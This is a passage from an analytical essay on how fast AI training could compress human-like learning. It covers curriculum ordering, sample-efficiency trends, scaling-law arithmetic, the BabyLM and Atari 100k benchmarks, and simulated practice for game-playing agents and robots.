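Byrnes also thought that some learning has to be serial because some knowledge depends on other knowledge. His example was that people must learn multiplication before nonabelian cohomology, a topic in advanced mathematics. Schools handle this by teaching material in a set order, whereas AI developers usually shuffle their training data.

*Curriculum Learning* (2021), a survey of the subject, credits Yoshua Bengio and colleagues with the first formal account of easy-to-hard training for machines, in 2009. In one of their experiments, they first trained a small language model on text limited to the 5,000 most common words, then added 5,000 words at a time until the vocabulary reached 20,000. It predicted text better than a model trained on all 20,000 words from the start. The survey describes consistent gains in several fields but notes that mainstream work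 never adopted the method.

*When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers with different orderings and paces. Ordering examples from easy to hard didn't help under normal conditions, but it did help when training was short or many of the labels were wrong. Even without a curriculum, the networks learned examples in a consistent order. This makes sense because a network can learn little from a hard example until it has the features needed to recognise it. Shuffling therefore wastes some training on examples that come too early, but the network can still learn them on later passes.

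Experiments like this may miss what matters about a school curriculum, which is the order of whole subjects, such as arithmetic before algebra. *Learning to Learn* (2022) points out that they usually rearrange examples within a single task, which the network can study many times, whereas its own experiments vary the order of whole classes or tasks.

The order of training data could matter more when data is scarce. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, and listed curricula among the approaches it encouraged. Many teams tried them, mostly without success. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports a significant improvement from one curriculum, but the most consistent gains came from changing the models, training objectives, text preparation and training settings.

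Later studies are more encouraging. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders texts by how much they influence the model during training, instead of by how difficult people consider them. Among several combinations tested, the largest gains over random order were 12.42 percentage points for one type of model and 4.62 points for another that is closer to the type used in chatbots. The paper suggests that these gains come more from the dynamics of training than from any resemblance to how children learn.

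A curriculum might also help by keeping bad text out for most of the run. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tests this with three curricula whose models peaked early and then got worse. The researchers took the text each model had seen before its peak, shuffled it and trained again. This beat training on all the text in random order, so part of the benefit came from leaving text out. Keeping the selected text in its curriculum order did better still, so order helped too. But the researchers chose these curricula because their models had done well early on, which probably makes the effect look larger than it usually is.

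The benefit of ordering training data by difficulty may shrink as models grow. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same phases of learning but spent different amounts of time in each. Random order made training less stable in the smaller models, and the difference narrowed in the larger ones. Sorting by difficulty also changed which sources came first, so the experiment can't show whether the difficulty or the source order mattered.

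Order matters more in reinforcement learning, because a model that never solves a problem gets no signal about how to improve. Li and colleagues removed the problems that their model always or never solved, and favoured those it solved about half the time. As a model improves, some problems become too easy and others come within reach, so what it should practise next depends on what it has already learned, much as it does for a pupil.

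Even so, learning things in a strict order would not cause much delay on fast hardware. Twelve years of school at 1,000 hours a year is 12,000 hours of lessons. A learner running at 80 times real time could take them one after another in 150 hours, or about six days. Byrnes's 140 days are already enough for all 30 years of experience to happen in sequence. Learning in order becomes a serious obstacle only when the lessons are slow.

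### Lessons that wait for the world

Byrnes considered a scenario in which the only way to train a general AI was to have it control a robot for tens of thousands of hours, handling objects and talking to people. Even infinitely fast chips would not speed up that training. He thought this scenario very unlikely, and expected videos, books and virtual worlds to provide nearly all the training, with a little physical practice at the end.

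Even when learning requires slow, physical experience, using many copies of the AI might save most of the time. One robot working day and night would need almost three and a half years for 30,000 hours of practice. A thousand robots could do it in 30 hours, if the developer could combine what they learned. Practice can be compressed this way as long as the lessons don't depend on one another.

The combination of slow feedback and dependent lessons is much harder to compress. Imagine an AI that learns to design drugs for a disease in which each trial takes two years. Suppose that the skill takes at least five rounds of trials, because each set of designs builds on the last set of results, and that the critical batch is 20 trials. McCandlish and colleagues' relation then gives:

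rounds = 5 × (1 + 20 ÷ trials per round)

| Trials at once | Rounds | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 210 years |
| 20 | 10 | 20 years |
| 200 | 5.5 | 11 years |
| No limit | 5 | 10 years |

The numbers are invented, but any skill of this kind would follow the same pattern. Running more trials in parallel saves a great deal of time at first and then almost none. Better chips would shorten only the computation between rounds.

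How often this happens is less clear. People face the same delays, and few drug designers see more than a handful of their own drugs through trials. Their skill must come mainly from other evidence, such as laboratory tests and the records of earlier trials, and an AI could read those records in a day. Foresters can learn how a wood matures over 80 years by studying existing woods of different ages. An AI that only has to match human experts may therefore need few slow experiments of its own. It would need more where no records exist, such as for a new type of drug or a tree species in a climate where it has never grown.

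Running many copies in parallel also can't reproduce every kind of long experience. Thirty copies that each ran a company for a year would gather 30 company-years of experience, but none would have seen how a first-year decision turned out in the tenth year. If experienced managers are good because they have seen such delayed results, an AI could learn the same skill only by running a company for years or by studying the records of others who had.

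Sevilla and colleagues' limit on run length would not apply to such skills, because it depends on a lab being able to catch up by starting later with better hardware. A lab that expected to need ten years of trial results would have good reason to begin at once, and a rival that started five years later could not catch up by buying more chips.

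## Sample efficiency and how fast it is improving

When each training example takes years to obtain, the most reliable way to save time is to learn from fewer examples. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one program reads 100 million words and predicts new text as well as another that has read a billion, it is ten times as sample-efficient. Forecasters could use a steady trend in this ratio to estimate when AI will learn from as little data as people do, but most published trends measure something else.

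### Saving compute and saving data

The usual trends are about compute efficiency, or how few operations a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency and sample efficiency can differ enormously, as the comparison of Llama 3.1 405B with a childhood showed.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019 and that he can now train a slightly better model for about $73. That 600-fold saving reflects cheaper chips, better code and better text. It doesn't show whether the new model needed less text than the old one.

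Developers can gain compute efficiency by giving up sample efficiency. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed its predecessor Gopher with about the same amount of compute, using a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of such savings, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. They measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from LSTMs (the main type of language model before transformers), they saved a factor of 7.9.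 Adding published estimates for improvements the team had not tested brought the total to a factor of about 76.

They also trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the savings multiply as follows:

352 (LSTMs to transformers) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

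Most of the measured progress therefore came from two changes that help only in large training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only about twentyfold. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A modern design used in ever larger runs appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but does not improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer. These estimates are long extrapolations from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM results would change them a lot. Even so, forecasters have good reason not to assume that "threefold a year" reflects a steady flow of new ideas.

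Better text explains much of the rest. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Switching to the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching to the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Better text lets a model reach the same score with fewer tokens, but developers obtain it by selecting from much larger web scrapes, so this gain doesn't show that the learner has improved.

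Parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, so a design that cuts the necessary compute by some factor cuts the text by about the square root of that factor. The square root of the 3.7-fold compute saving is 1.9, so, as a rough estimate, six years of better designs halved the text needed at this small scale.

Trends that appear to agree may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that compute requirements halve every six to eight months. Two are for training a model, and the third is for running a finished one.

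*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the company Prime Intellect, comes closer to measuring data. AI agents tried to train a small model to a fixed loss in as few updates as possible. After about 10,000 runs, they had beaten the human record of 2,990 updates by reaching the target in 2,930. If every update uses the same amount of text, they needed 2 per cent less text.

### How much data a bigger model can save

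Dwarkesh's tenfold limit on the data that a larger model can save follows from the Chinchilla law, which predicts a model's loss L from its parameters N and its training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little text. DeepMind estimated α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

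Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget, more parameters mean less text. The best balance is the point where a small shift in either direction no longer helps:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is then β/α, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. In an infinitely large model, the parameter term disappears. The data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is as high as it was. Because the data term changes only as the power β of the amount of text, the possible saving is:

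(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Most of this saving is affordable, but the last part is not.

| Text used | Parameters needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1× | 1× |
| Half | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| A quarter | 12× | 3.1× |
| An eighth | 12,000× | 1,500× |

A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be about 20 times the size Dwarkesh guesses for frontier models. By this formula, it would need 4.5 times less text than frontier models.

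The calculation assumes that the original model had the best balance of parameters and text, but frontier models usually don't. Labs train smaller models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. Dwarkesh Podcast says some use up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla balance. For a model trained on 100 times as much, the same equation implies that infinite parameters would cut the text needed by a factor of about 140, and 20 times as many parameters would cut it by a factor of 45. Dwarkesh's limit is therefore too strict for many real models. But even a 140-fold saving would only reduce a hundred-thousandfold gap to about 700-fold.

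The law also describes a single pass over fresh text with the training methods of 2022. It sets no limit on how far a lab could reduce the data it needs by training on the same text more than once or using a different learning algorithm.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to people and says that, if the law holds for brains, a brain would need about 10,000 lifetimes of data to make the best use of its computation. As a check, the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens for a network with 100 trillion parameters. That is 20,000 lifetimes of data if a lifetime contains 100 billion tokens of sensory data, but 10 million if only words count.

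The paper concludes that brains are "drastically undertrained" and that an ideal learner could do far better than a person. That may be true, but the Chinchilla law is weak evidence for it. The law predicts that even an infinitely large network, trained on as many words as a person encounters, would be bad at predicting text, yet people learn very well from that many words. A commenter replying to the remark *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* similarly objects that a formula fitted to current language models need not apply to people. If brains follow a different law, the Chinchilla formula can't be used to calculate how many lifetimes of data they should have.

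### Getting more from the same text

Training a model repeatedly on the same text helps up to a point. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments showed rapidly diminishing returns after about 40 passes. In their formula, an extra pass never hurts, but a real model eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

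Later equations include this damage. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, start from the following one, where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The last term is the penalty for repetition, and P, δ, γ and κ are constants estimated from experiments. With one pass over the text, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that κ is greater than 1, so the penalty rises faster than the ratio of model size to text. This is a problem for a lab that wants to make up for a shortage of text with a huge model.

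Kim and colleagues found that the penalty depends heavily on the training settings. When trained on 200 million tokens with ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With that change, every increase in size helped.

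Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. The estimated losses with unlimited compute were 3.75 for the ordinary recipe, 3.43 with better settings, and 3.17 with better settings and many large models. The paper's figure of 5.17 times less data comes from these estimates. The best result without this extrapolation came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each and was worth 3.75 times the data.

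Modest improvements in loss can correspond to large savings in data. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would stay above about 1.9 however much text the model had. Their best recipe therefore removes about a third of the loss above that level. The ordinary recipe would need five times as much text to do the same, because loss falls so slowly as text increases. By the same formula, reducing the text needed by a factor of 100,000 would require removing about 93 per cent of the loss above 1.9.

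The saving stayed roughly constant when the experiment was repeated with up to 1.6 billion tokens. This is encouraging for labs with more text, but it also suggests that the better recipe improves sample efficiency by a fixed factor rather than one that grows with the amount of text.

The company Q Labs runs a public contest in sample efficiency, in which models may train on only 100 million tokens but with unlimited compute. In March, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026) reported that a group of models with 1.8 billion parameters each had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the saving to 12.9 times in June.

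Their method saves a copy of the model after every two passes, then raises the learning rate so that the next copy settles on a different solution. Each copy also learns from the previous one's predictions, which contain more information than the text alone because they show which other words were plausible. At the end, the method sets each copy's weight. On three simple tests of science and everyday knowledge, it did as well as the standard recipe would with 16 times the data.

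The saving is expensive. The longest version made 960 passes over the text:

6 × (1.8 × 10⁹ parameters) × (10⁸ tokens) × 960 passes ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

Training a model of the same size on a single pass through 1.29 billion fresh tokens would take about a seventy-fifth of that compute. Raising the gain in data efficiency from 12-fold to 12.9-fold took nearly four times as many passes through the data. Running a group of models also takes more compute than running one, although Kim and colleagues kept 83 per cent of the benefit when they trained one small model to imitate a group of eight.

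Applying this recipe to a frontier dataset would be impossible today because compute would again be the limit. Q Labs' models have 18 parameters for every token. With 20 trillion tokens, the same ratio gives 360 trillion parameters, and training for 960 passes over the data would take about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is 80,000 times the largest known training run. A lab could use a milder version, but that would probably save less data.

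The methods are more practical for specialised subjects, where text is scarce and the model already knows a lot. Kim and colleagues further trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies working together averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens in the usual way. Part of the gain came from correcting the usual training settings. A smaller batch alone raised the average on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

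Baron and colleagues' results suggest that easy improvements remain. They found that an earlier recipe for training on 100 million tokens reaches its best loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP and then gets worse with more compute. They trained many small models to learn how weight decay and learning rate should change with model size, the amount of text and the number of passes over it. They also treated adding models to the group as another way to use compute. Their recipe reached a loss of 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* tests another approach, which hides random parts of the text from the model so that no two passes are quite the same.

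### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which limits models to training on 10 million or 100 million words, has changed its other rules since it began in 2023. In 2025 the main tracks allowed ten passes over the text and set no limit on compute, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 challenge, which keeps the two word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

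Some of the best methods train the model to fill in blanks instead of always predicting the next word, so the same sentence can provide many different exercises. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track used a version that adjusts which words to hide as training proceeds. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Chinese contest in which the winning model also learned to predict how words are pronounced.

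*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) shows what such models can and can't do after training on 100 million words. Its best model learns how to divide words into fragments. The comparison model is the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, which uses GPT-2's design but was trained only on the contest's text.

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
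| Basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Properties of familiar things | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Keeping track of objects as they move | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

The models have clearly learned a good deal of grammar, but they do little better than guessing on the other tests. A ten-year-old who has heard a similar number of words knows what things are like and can remember which box a toy is in. A model that scores well on grammar may therefore still learn far less efficiently than a child.

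BabyLM gives forecasters only a rough guide to how fast sample efficiency is improving. The word limits have stayed the same, but the tests and rules have changed, and entrants can use very different amounts of compute. Comparing winning scores across years would not separate better learning from these other differences.

### Learning from one child's video

A child also sees what people are talking about, so researchers have tested whether video makes up for the shortage of words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published a study using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours. The researchers extracted 600,000 still images and 37,500 transcribed utterances from it.

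The model learned to match what someone said with what the camera recorded at the time. In a test on 22 words, it chose the right picture from four 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7 per cent on the same test.

So a general learning method can connect some words with objects from one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of language. But the test pictures came from the same child's recordings, which made the test easier. The model did much worse on unfamiliar pictures of objects on a white background, and a two-year-old can do far more with language than know 22 nouns.

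Emin Orhan estimated in 2023 how far this approach might go for vision alone. He trained models with up to 633 million parameters on up to 5,000 hours of video, much of it filmed from a person's point of view. From the trend, he calculated that a model with 2.5 billion parameters could recognise objects about as well as a person after 20,000 hours of high-resolution video, which is less than four years of a child's waking life. This estimate is not a demonstration, since it extrapolates in several directions at once, and the model also needs some labelled pictures. But it suggests that the gap between people and machines may be much smaller in recognising objects than in learning from text.

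### Two hours of Atari

The clearest gains in sample efficiency are in video games. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 actions, or just under two hours of play, to learn each of 26 games from the screen. Scores are scaled so that 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the performance of a human tester who had also practised for about two hours.

| Program | Year | Median score | Mean score |
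|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 14% | 44% |
| SPR | 2020 | 42% | 70% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 109% | 194% |
| BBF | 2023 | 92% | 225% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 129% | 243% |

The median is a better guide than the mean, because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean. By 2021, a program that started with no knowledge of objects or games could outscore the tester on more than half of the games after the same amount of practice.

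DeepMind's DQN, which made Atari games a well-known test of AI in 2015, played each game for about 38 days. In 2021, EfficientZero did about as well with 1/500 of the play, so sample efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year over those six years. Progress then slowed, and the best median score in the table rose only from 109 to 129 per cent between 2021 and 2024.

Some of the early gain was easy because DQN's designers had not tried to reduce the amount of experience it needed. In 2019 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues got results comparable to SimPLe's by making an existing program update itself more often per action. The benchmark also favors machines, because SimPLe's creators chose games that existing programs could already learn and left out notoriously difficult ones such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player may go a long time without scoring.

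EfficientZero needs less real play because it learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses the predictions to plan its moves. In the comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes objects to counting only the real play. AlphaZero needed 40 million games against itself, and he would still want to know that number if it had learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest "in its head". People don't take in anything new while they replay a memory, so imagined practice uses up some of their waking hours too.

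Byrnes is right that this matters when comparing a machine with a brain. But he accepts that the technique helps someone who has plenty of compute and little data, which is the situation forecasters worry about.

The essay estimates a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. According to the essay, most ways of closing the gap will probably use more compute than today's frontier systems, as also happened in the experiments with limited text.

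### Gwern's proposal for very large networks

Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024, last revised June 2026) suggests that labs have chosen the wrong combination of model, data and training method. Gwern proposes using very large weight updates to train a network far larger than today's on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset.

Large updates would make it hard for the network to memorise details. It would perform poorly for most of its training, but might eventually jump, or "catapult", to a solution based on general rules. Researchers have seen something similar in small networks trained on arithmetic, which may suddenly start to solve new problems long after memorising their examples. Gwern thinks this could explain why people remember so little of what they read but can apply it so widely.

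Gwern rates the idea "unlikely" to be right. The essay proposes training networks with several trillion parameters for relatively few updates, then testing whether they handle difficult arithmetic and deliberately misleading images better than ordinary networks. It doesn't report a test at that scale.

Kim and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, since very large models improved on limited text once the settings discouraged memorisation. But those models had at most seven parameters per token, while a brain has about 500,000 synapses for every word a person hears or reads while growing up. The models also improved smoothly, with no sign of a sudden jump.

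The computation would be feasible. One pass over 200 million tokens with a 5-trillion-parameter model takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so even 100 passes would use about a thousandth as much compute as the largest known training run. A small test would use even less compute, but it might not settle the question because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, an algorithm that works only at large scale can look useless at small scale.

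### What a forecaster can extrapolate

When a forecaster uses a published rate of algorithmic progress to calculate when AI will need as little data as a person, the answer depends almost entirely on which rate they choose. The table shows how long it would take to close a hundred-thousandfold gap at different rates.

| Assumption | Yearly saving in data | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency triples yearly, and data efficiency does too | 3× | 10 |
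| Compute efficiency triples yearly, and data needs fall by its square root | 1.7× | 21 |
| Small-scale gains from better designs and text (Dwarkesh Podcast), square root | 1.25× | 51 |
| Small-scale gains from better designs alone (Dwarkesh Podcast), square root | 1.11× | 107 |

The top row is a mistake because it treats a saving in compute as an equal saving in data. The lower rows are more careful but still unreliable. The square root is only a rough conversion, and gains from better filtering can't continue for decades because the supply of good pages is finite. The small experiments may also miss improvements that matter only in large models.

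Dwarkesh doubts that sample efficiency has improved much over the last few years. He thinks labs have mainly collected more and better data. As evidence, he cites Epoch AI's finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy a model's knowledge, but not its training method, by training on its answers. This is suggestive, but competitors can also get training methods by hiring each other's researchers, reading published papers or rediscovering the methods themselves.

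The limited-text experiments show that he is too pessimistic about what is possible, even if he is right about what labs have done. A forecaster can reasonably assume that a lab with spare compute could need five to fifteen times less text when working with a small or specialised dataset. I am less confident of even a fivefold saving at frontier scale, because the methods need so much computation.

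This evidence doesn't support a steady yearly rate of improvement. In Gundlach and colleagues' history, the large gains came from a couple of major changes, with long periods of small improvements before and after. Sample efficiency on Atari also improved quickly and then more slowly. Forecasters should therefore estimate the probability that a learner as efficient as a person will be discovered in each period, as Byrnes does, instead of extrapolating a date from a trend. That probability may rise if AI takes over more of the research. Prime Intellect's agents have already beaten people at tuning a training run, although their 2 per cent saving is a much smaller advance than a new learning algorithm would be.

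## Simulated experience as a substitute for time in the world

A learner that needs fewer examples spends less time collecting them. A developer can also generate examples by having the learner practise in a simulator, such as a game or a physics engine. If the simulator runs faster than the real world, or in thousands of copies, practice requires chips and electricity rather than years. Compute is then the scarce input, as the best-known forecasts assume.

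According to Boels (2025), one graphics chip can run 10,000 simulated environments for robots at once. A thousand chips would produce 100,000 years of simulated practice in under four days.

The argument has four premises. The simulator must respond to the learner's actions much as the world would. It must be cheap enough to run that a lab can afford all the practice the learner needs. It must offer enough variety that the learner can't succeed by memorising a few situations. Finally, the skill must carry over to the real task. Even with an accurate simulator, it may not carry over if the learner comes to rely on information it won't have in the real world, such as the exact position of every object.

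### Games, where the simulator is the real thing

A program that learns StarCraft II practises in the game itself, so there is little concern about whether the simulation is accurate or the skills transfer. Cotra estimated that AlphaStar practised for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI Five for 7,000, while a human professional trains for a few years. Totals based on the developers' own numbers differ from Cotra's.

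Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe training 12 agents for 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once for each agent. At normal game speed, this makes:

16,000 matches × 12 agents × 44 days ≈ 23,000 years

The matches do seem to have run at roughly normal speed. Each agent learned from about 50,000 steps a second, used every step twice, and took a step every 0.37 seconds of game time on average. That comes to about 13,000 years for all 12 agents. Cotra's figure is therefore at least 17 times too high. She may have counted 16,000 matches for each of the 16 machines that chose an agent's moves, which would give 370,000 years.

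(The 14 days that Byrnes used for AlphaStar belong to an earlier version. With 44 days, his brain-like learner would need 440 days for its 30 years of experience, which is longer than labs like to let a run last.)

For OpenAI Five, the total depends on which run one counts. OpenAI puts the main run at about 45,000 years of play over ten months, during which the game and the program both kept changing. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also describe a second run, called Rerun, which started from scratch with the final set-up:

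54,000 rounds × 32 updates × 983,040 time steps × 0.133 seconds ≈ 7,200 years

Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original, so Cotra's figure of 7,000 is a fair measure of the practice the skill requires once developers know how to train the system. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) multiplies the amount of play by five, because a copy of the network controls each of a team's five heroes.

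| Program | What is counted | Years of play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Cotra's figure | 400,000 |
| AlphaStar | All 12 agents | 23,000 |
| AlphaStar | One agent | 1,900 |
| OpenAI Five | Cotra's figure | 7,000 |
| OpenAI Five | Rerun | 7,200 |
| OpenAI Five | Main run | 45,000 |
| OpenAI Five | Main run, each hero separately | 225,000 |

The estimate of AlphaStar's practice, which Cotra used as evidence against the lifetime anchor, falls from 10,000 lifetimes to about 700. That is still hundreds of times more than a person gets, so her argument still holds, but AlphaStar no longer looks far less efficient than OpenAI Five.

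All of OpenAI Five's years of play came from running games in parallel. The games ran at about half normal speed because this let the machines run slightly more than twice as many at once. A single game could take two hours. Learning only from finished games would have allowed about 3,600 successive rounds of learning in ten months. The team instead sent fragments of about 30 seconds of play for training, using the network's own estimate of how well the game was going in place of the final result. The main run made about seven million updates.

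The program also needed fresh play to learn from. In early training, using each piece of play two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent at all. A simulator that readily produces new games is therefore more useful to this kind of learner than a large archive of old ones.

Even with a perfect simulator, an agent may not discover good strategies on its own. In StarCraft, an agent that tries things at random will almost never hit on the long sequence of steps needed to build an air force and use it well, so it never finds out that the strategy works. To get around this, Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Imitation alone put the program above 84 per cent of ranked players, and the thousands of years of practice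 raised it above 99.8 per cent. In smaller experiments, an agent trained without any human data was so weak that it would have lost nearly every game to the full version.

### Robots that practise in many wrong simulators

No simulator matches a real robot exactly. The usual remedy is to train in thousands of simulators, each inaccurate in a different way. The object may be slippery or heavy, the motors may be weak, or the signals may arrive late. A learner that copes with all of these variations has a good chance of coping with the real robot, because the real robot is just another variation.

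In 2018 OpenAI used this method to teach a humanlike robot hand to turn a block to requested positions. Without the variations, the program learned the task after about three years of simulated practice, but on the real hand it typically failed before completing one turn. With them, it needed about 100 years of simulated practice and typically managed 13 turns in a row on the real hand. The team had made up for an inaccurate simulator with over 30 times as much practice, and the full 100 years took about two days to run.

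A year later, the same kind of hand solved a Rubik's cube. The training program widened the variations whenever the learner coped with the existing ones, and the simulated practice came to about 13,000 years. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to handle the cube. The hand succeeded 60 per cent of the time on scrambles that took 15 turns to undo, and 20 per cent of the time on the hardest ones. Cotra gave this robot as an example of how developers might train machines for factory work such as tying knots and folding. The result is good evidence that dexterity learned in simulation can carry over to the real world, though those success rates are too low for factory work.

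### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) argues that robots have far too little experience to learn from. He estimates that a person would take about 100,000 years to read and view the material that trains large models. Robots need video matched with the commands that moved the motors, which the internet doesn't contain. The largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data, collected in under a year by many people and robots working at once. At that pace, he says, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

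Most robot data comes from people who steer a robot through a task by remote control. Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of this work produces eight hours of data.

He doesn't think simulation can substitute for real-world experience in manual work. It works well for flying, walking and even backflips. But a grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces with microscopic irregularities, which engineers can hardly measure, let alone model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but two-dimensional images don't show exactly how the fingers moved.

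Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but it covers a narrow range of movements.

The 100,000-year figure assumes that data collection stays slow, but collection has sped up. In July 2026, Xiaomi (2026) released a model trained on 100,000 hours (over 11 years) of data from people handling objects in more than 1,700 settings. The people used hand-held grippers that record their movements, so the company didn't need a robot for every collector. At $20 an hour, 100,000 years of such recordings would cost about $17.5 billion. The largest technology companies spend more than that on data centres every year.

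Robots may not need so much data. Goldberg expects them to need more than language models do, because physical work is more complex. But most of the internet's text is irrelevant to a task like loading a dishwasher, and children become good with their hands within a few years. Xiaomi found that its model's errors in predicting movements fell steadily as the data and the model grew. Such a trend lets a company plan how much data to buy, although it doesn't show how small the errors must become before the robot is useful.

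The variety of a robot's training data may matter more than the number of hours, since ten thousand hours in one tidy laboratory would leave the robot unprepared for most kitchens. *world models for robotics* points out that text and photographs record the disorder of real life, whereas robot data covers only what researchers thought to demonstrate.

By late 2026, researchers had begun using simulation for the kind of work Goldberg thought it unsuitable for. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) describes researchers using it to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. New models also need much less data for each task. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 learns a task from five demonstrations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026). Dream Labs' Dream-1 can control a new two-armed robot without any demonstrations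 from that robot, according to the company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026).

Performance still drops when the surroundings change. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model that learned from 50,000 hours of first-person video of people and then from a smaller amount of robot data. On simulated tasks, it succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the test scenes were as tidy as those in its robot training, and 69 per cent when the testers randomised them. Goldberg said in 2025 that robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years. He could still be right, even though companies now collect data much faster than they did then.

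### Practising inside a learned model

A learned world model is a network trained on examples to predict what tends to happen next, unlike a physics engine, which engineers write by hand. The developer records an agent's observations, actions and rewards, and trains the network to predict the next observation and reward. The agent then practises on the predictions. It chooses an action and the model predicts the result. This repeats for many steps, and the training program then strengthens the choices that led to high predicted rewards. In most versions, the agent also returns to the real environment from time to time, and its new experience corrects the model.

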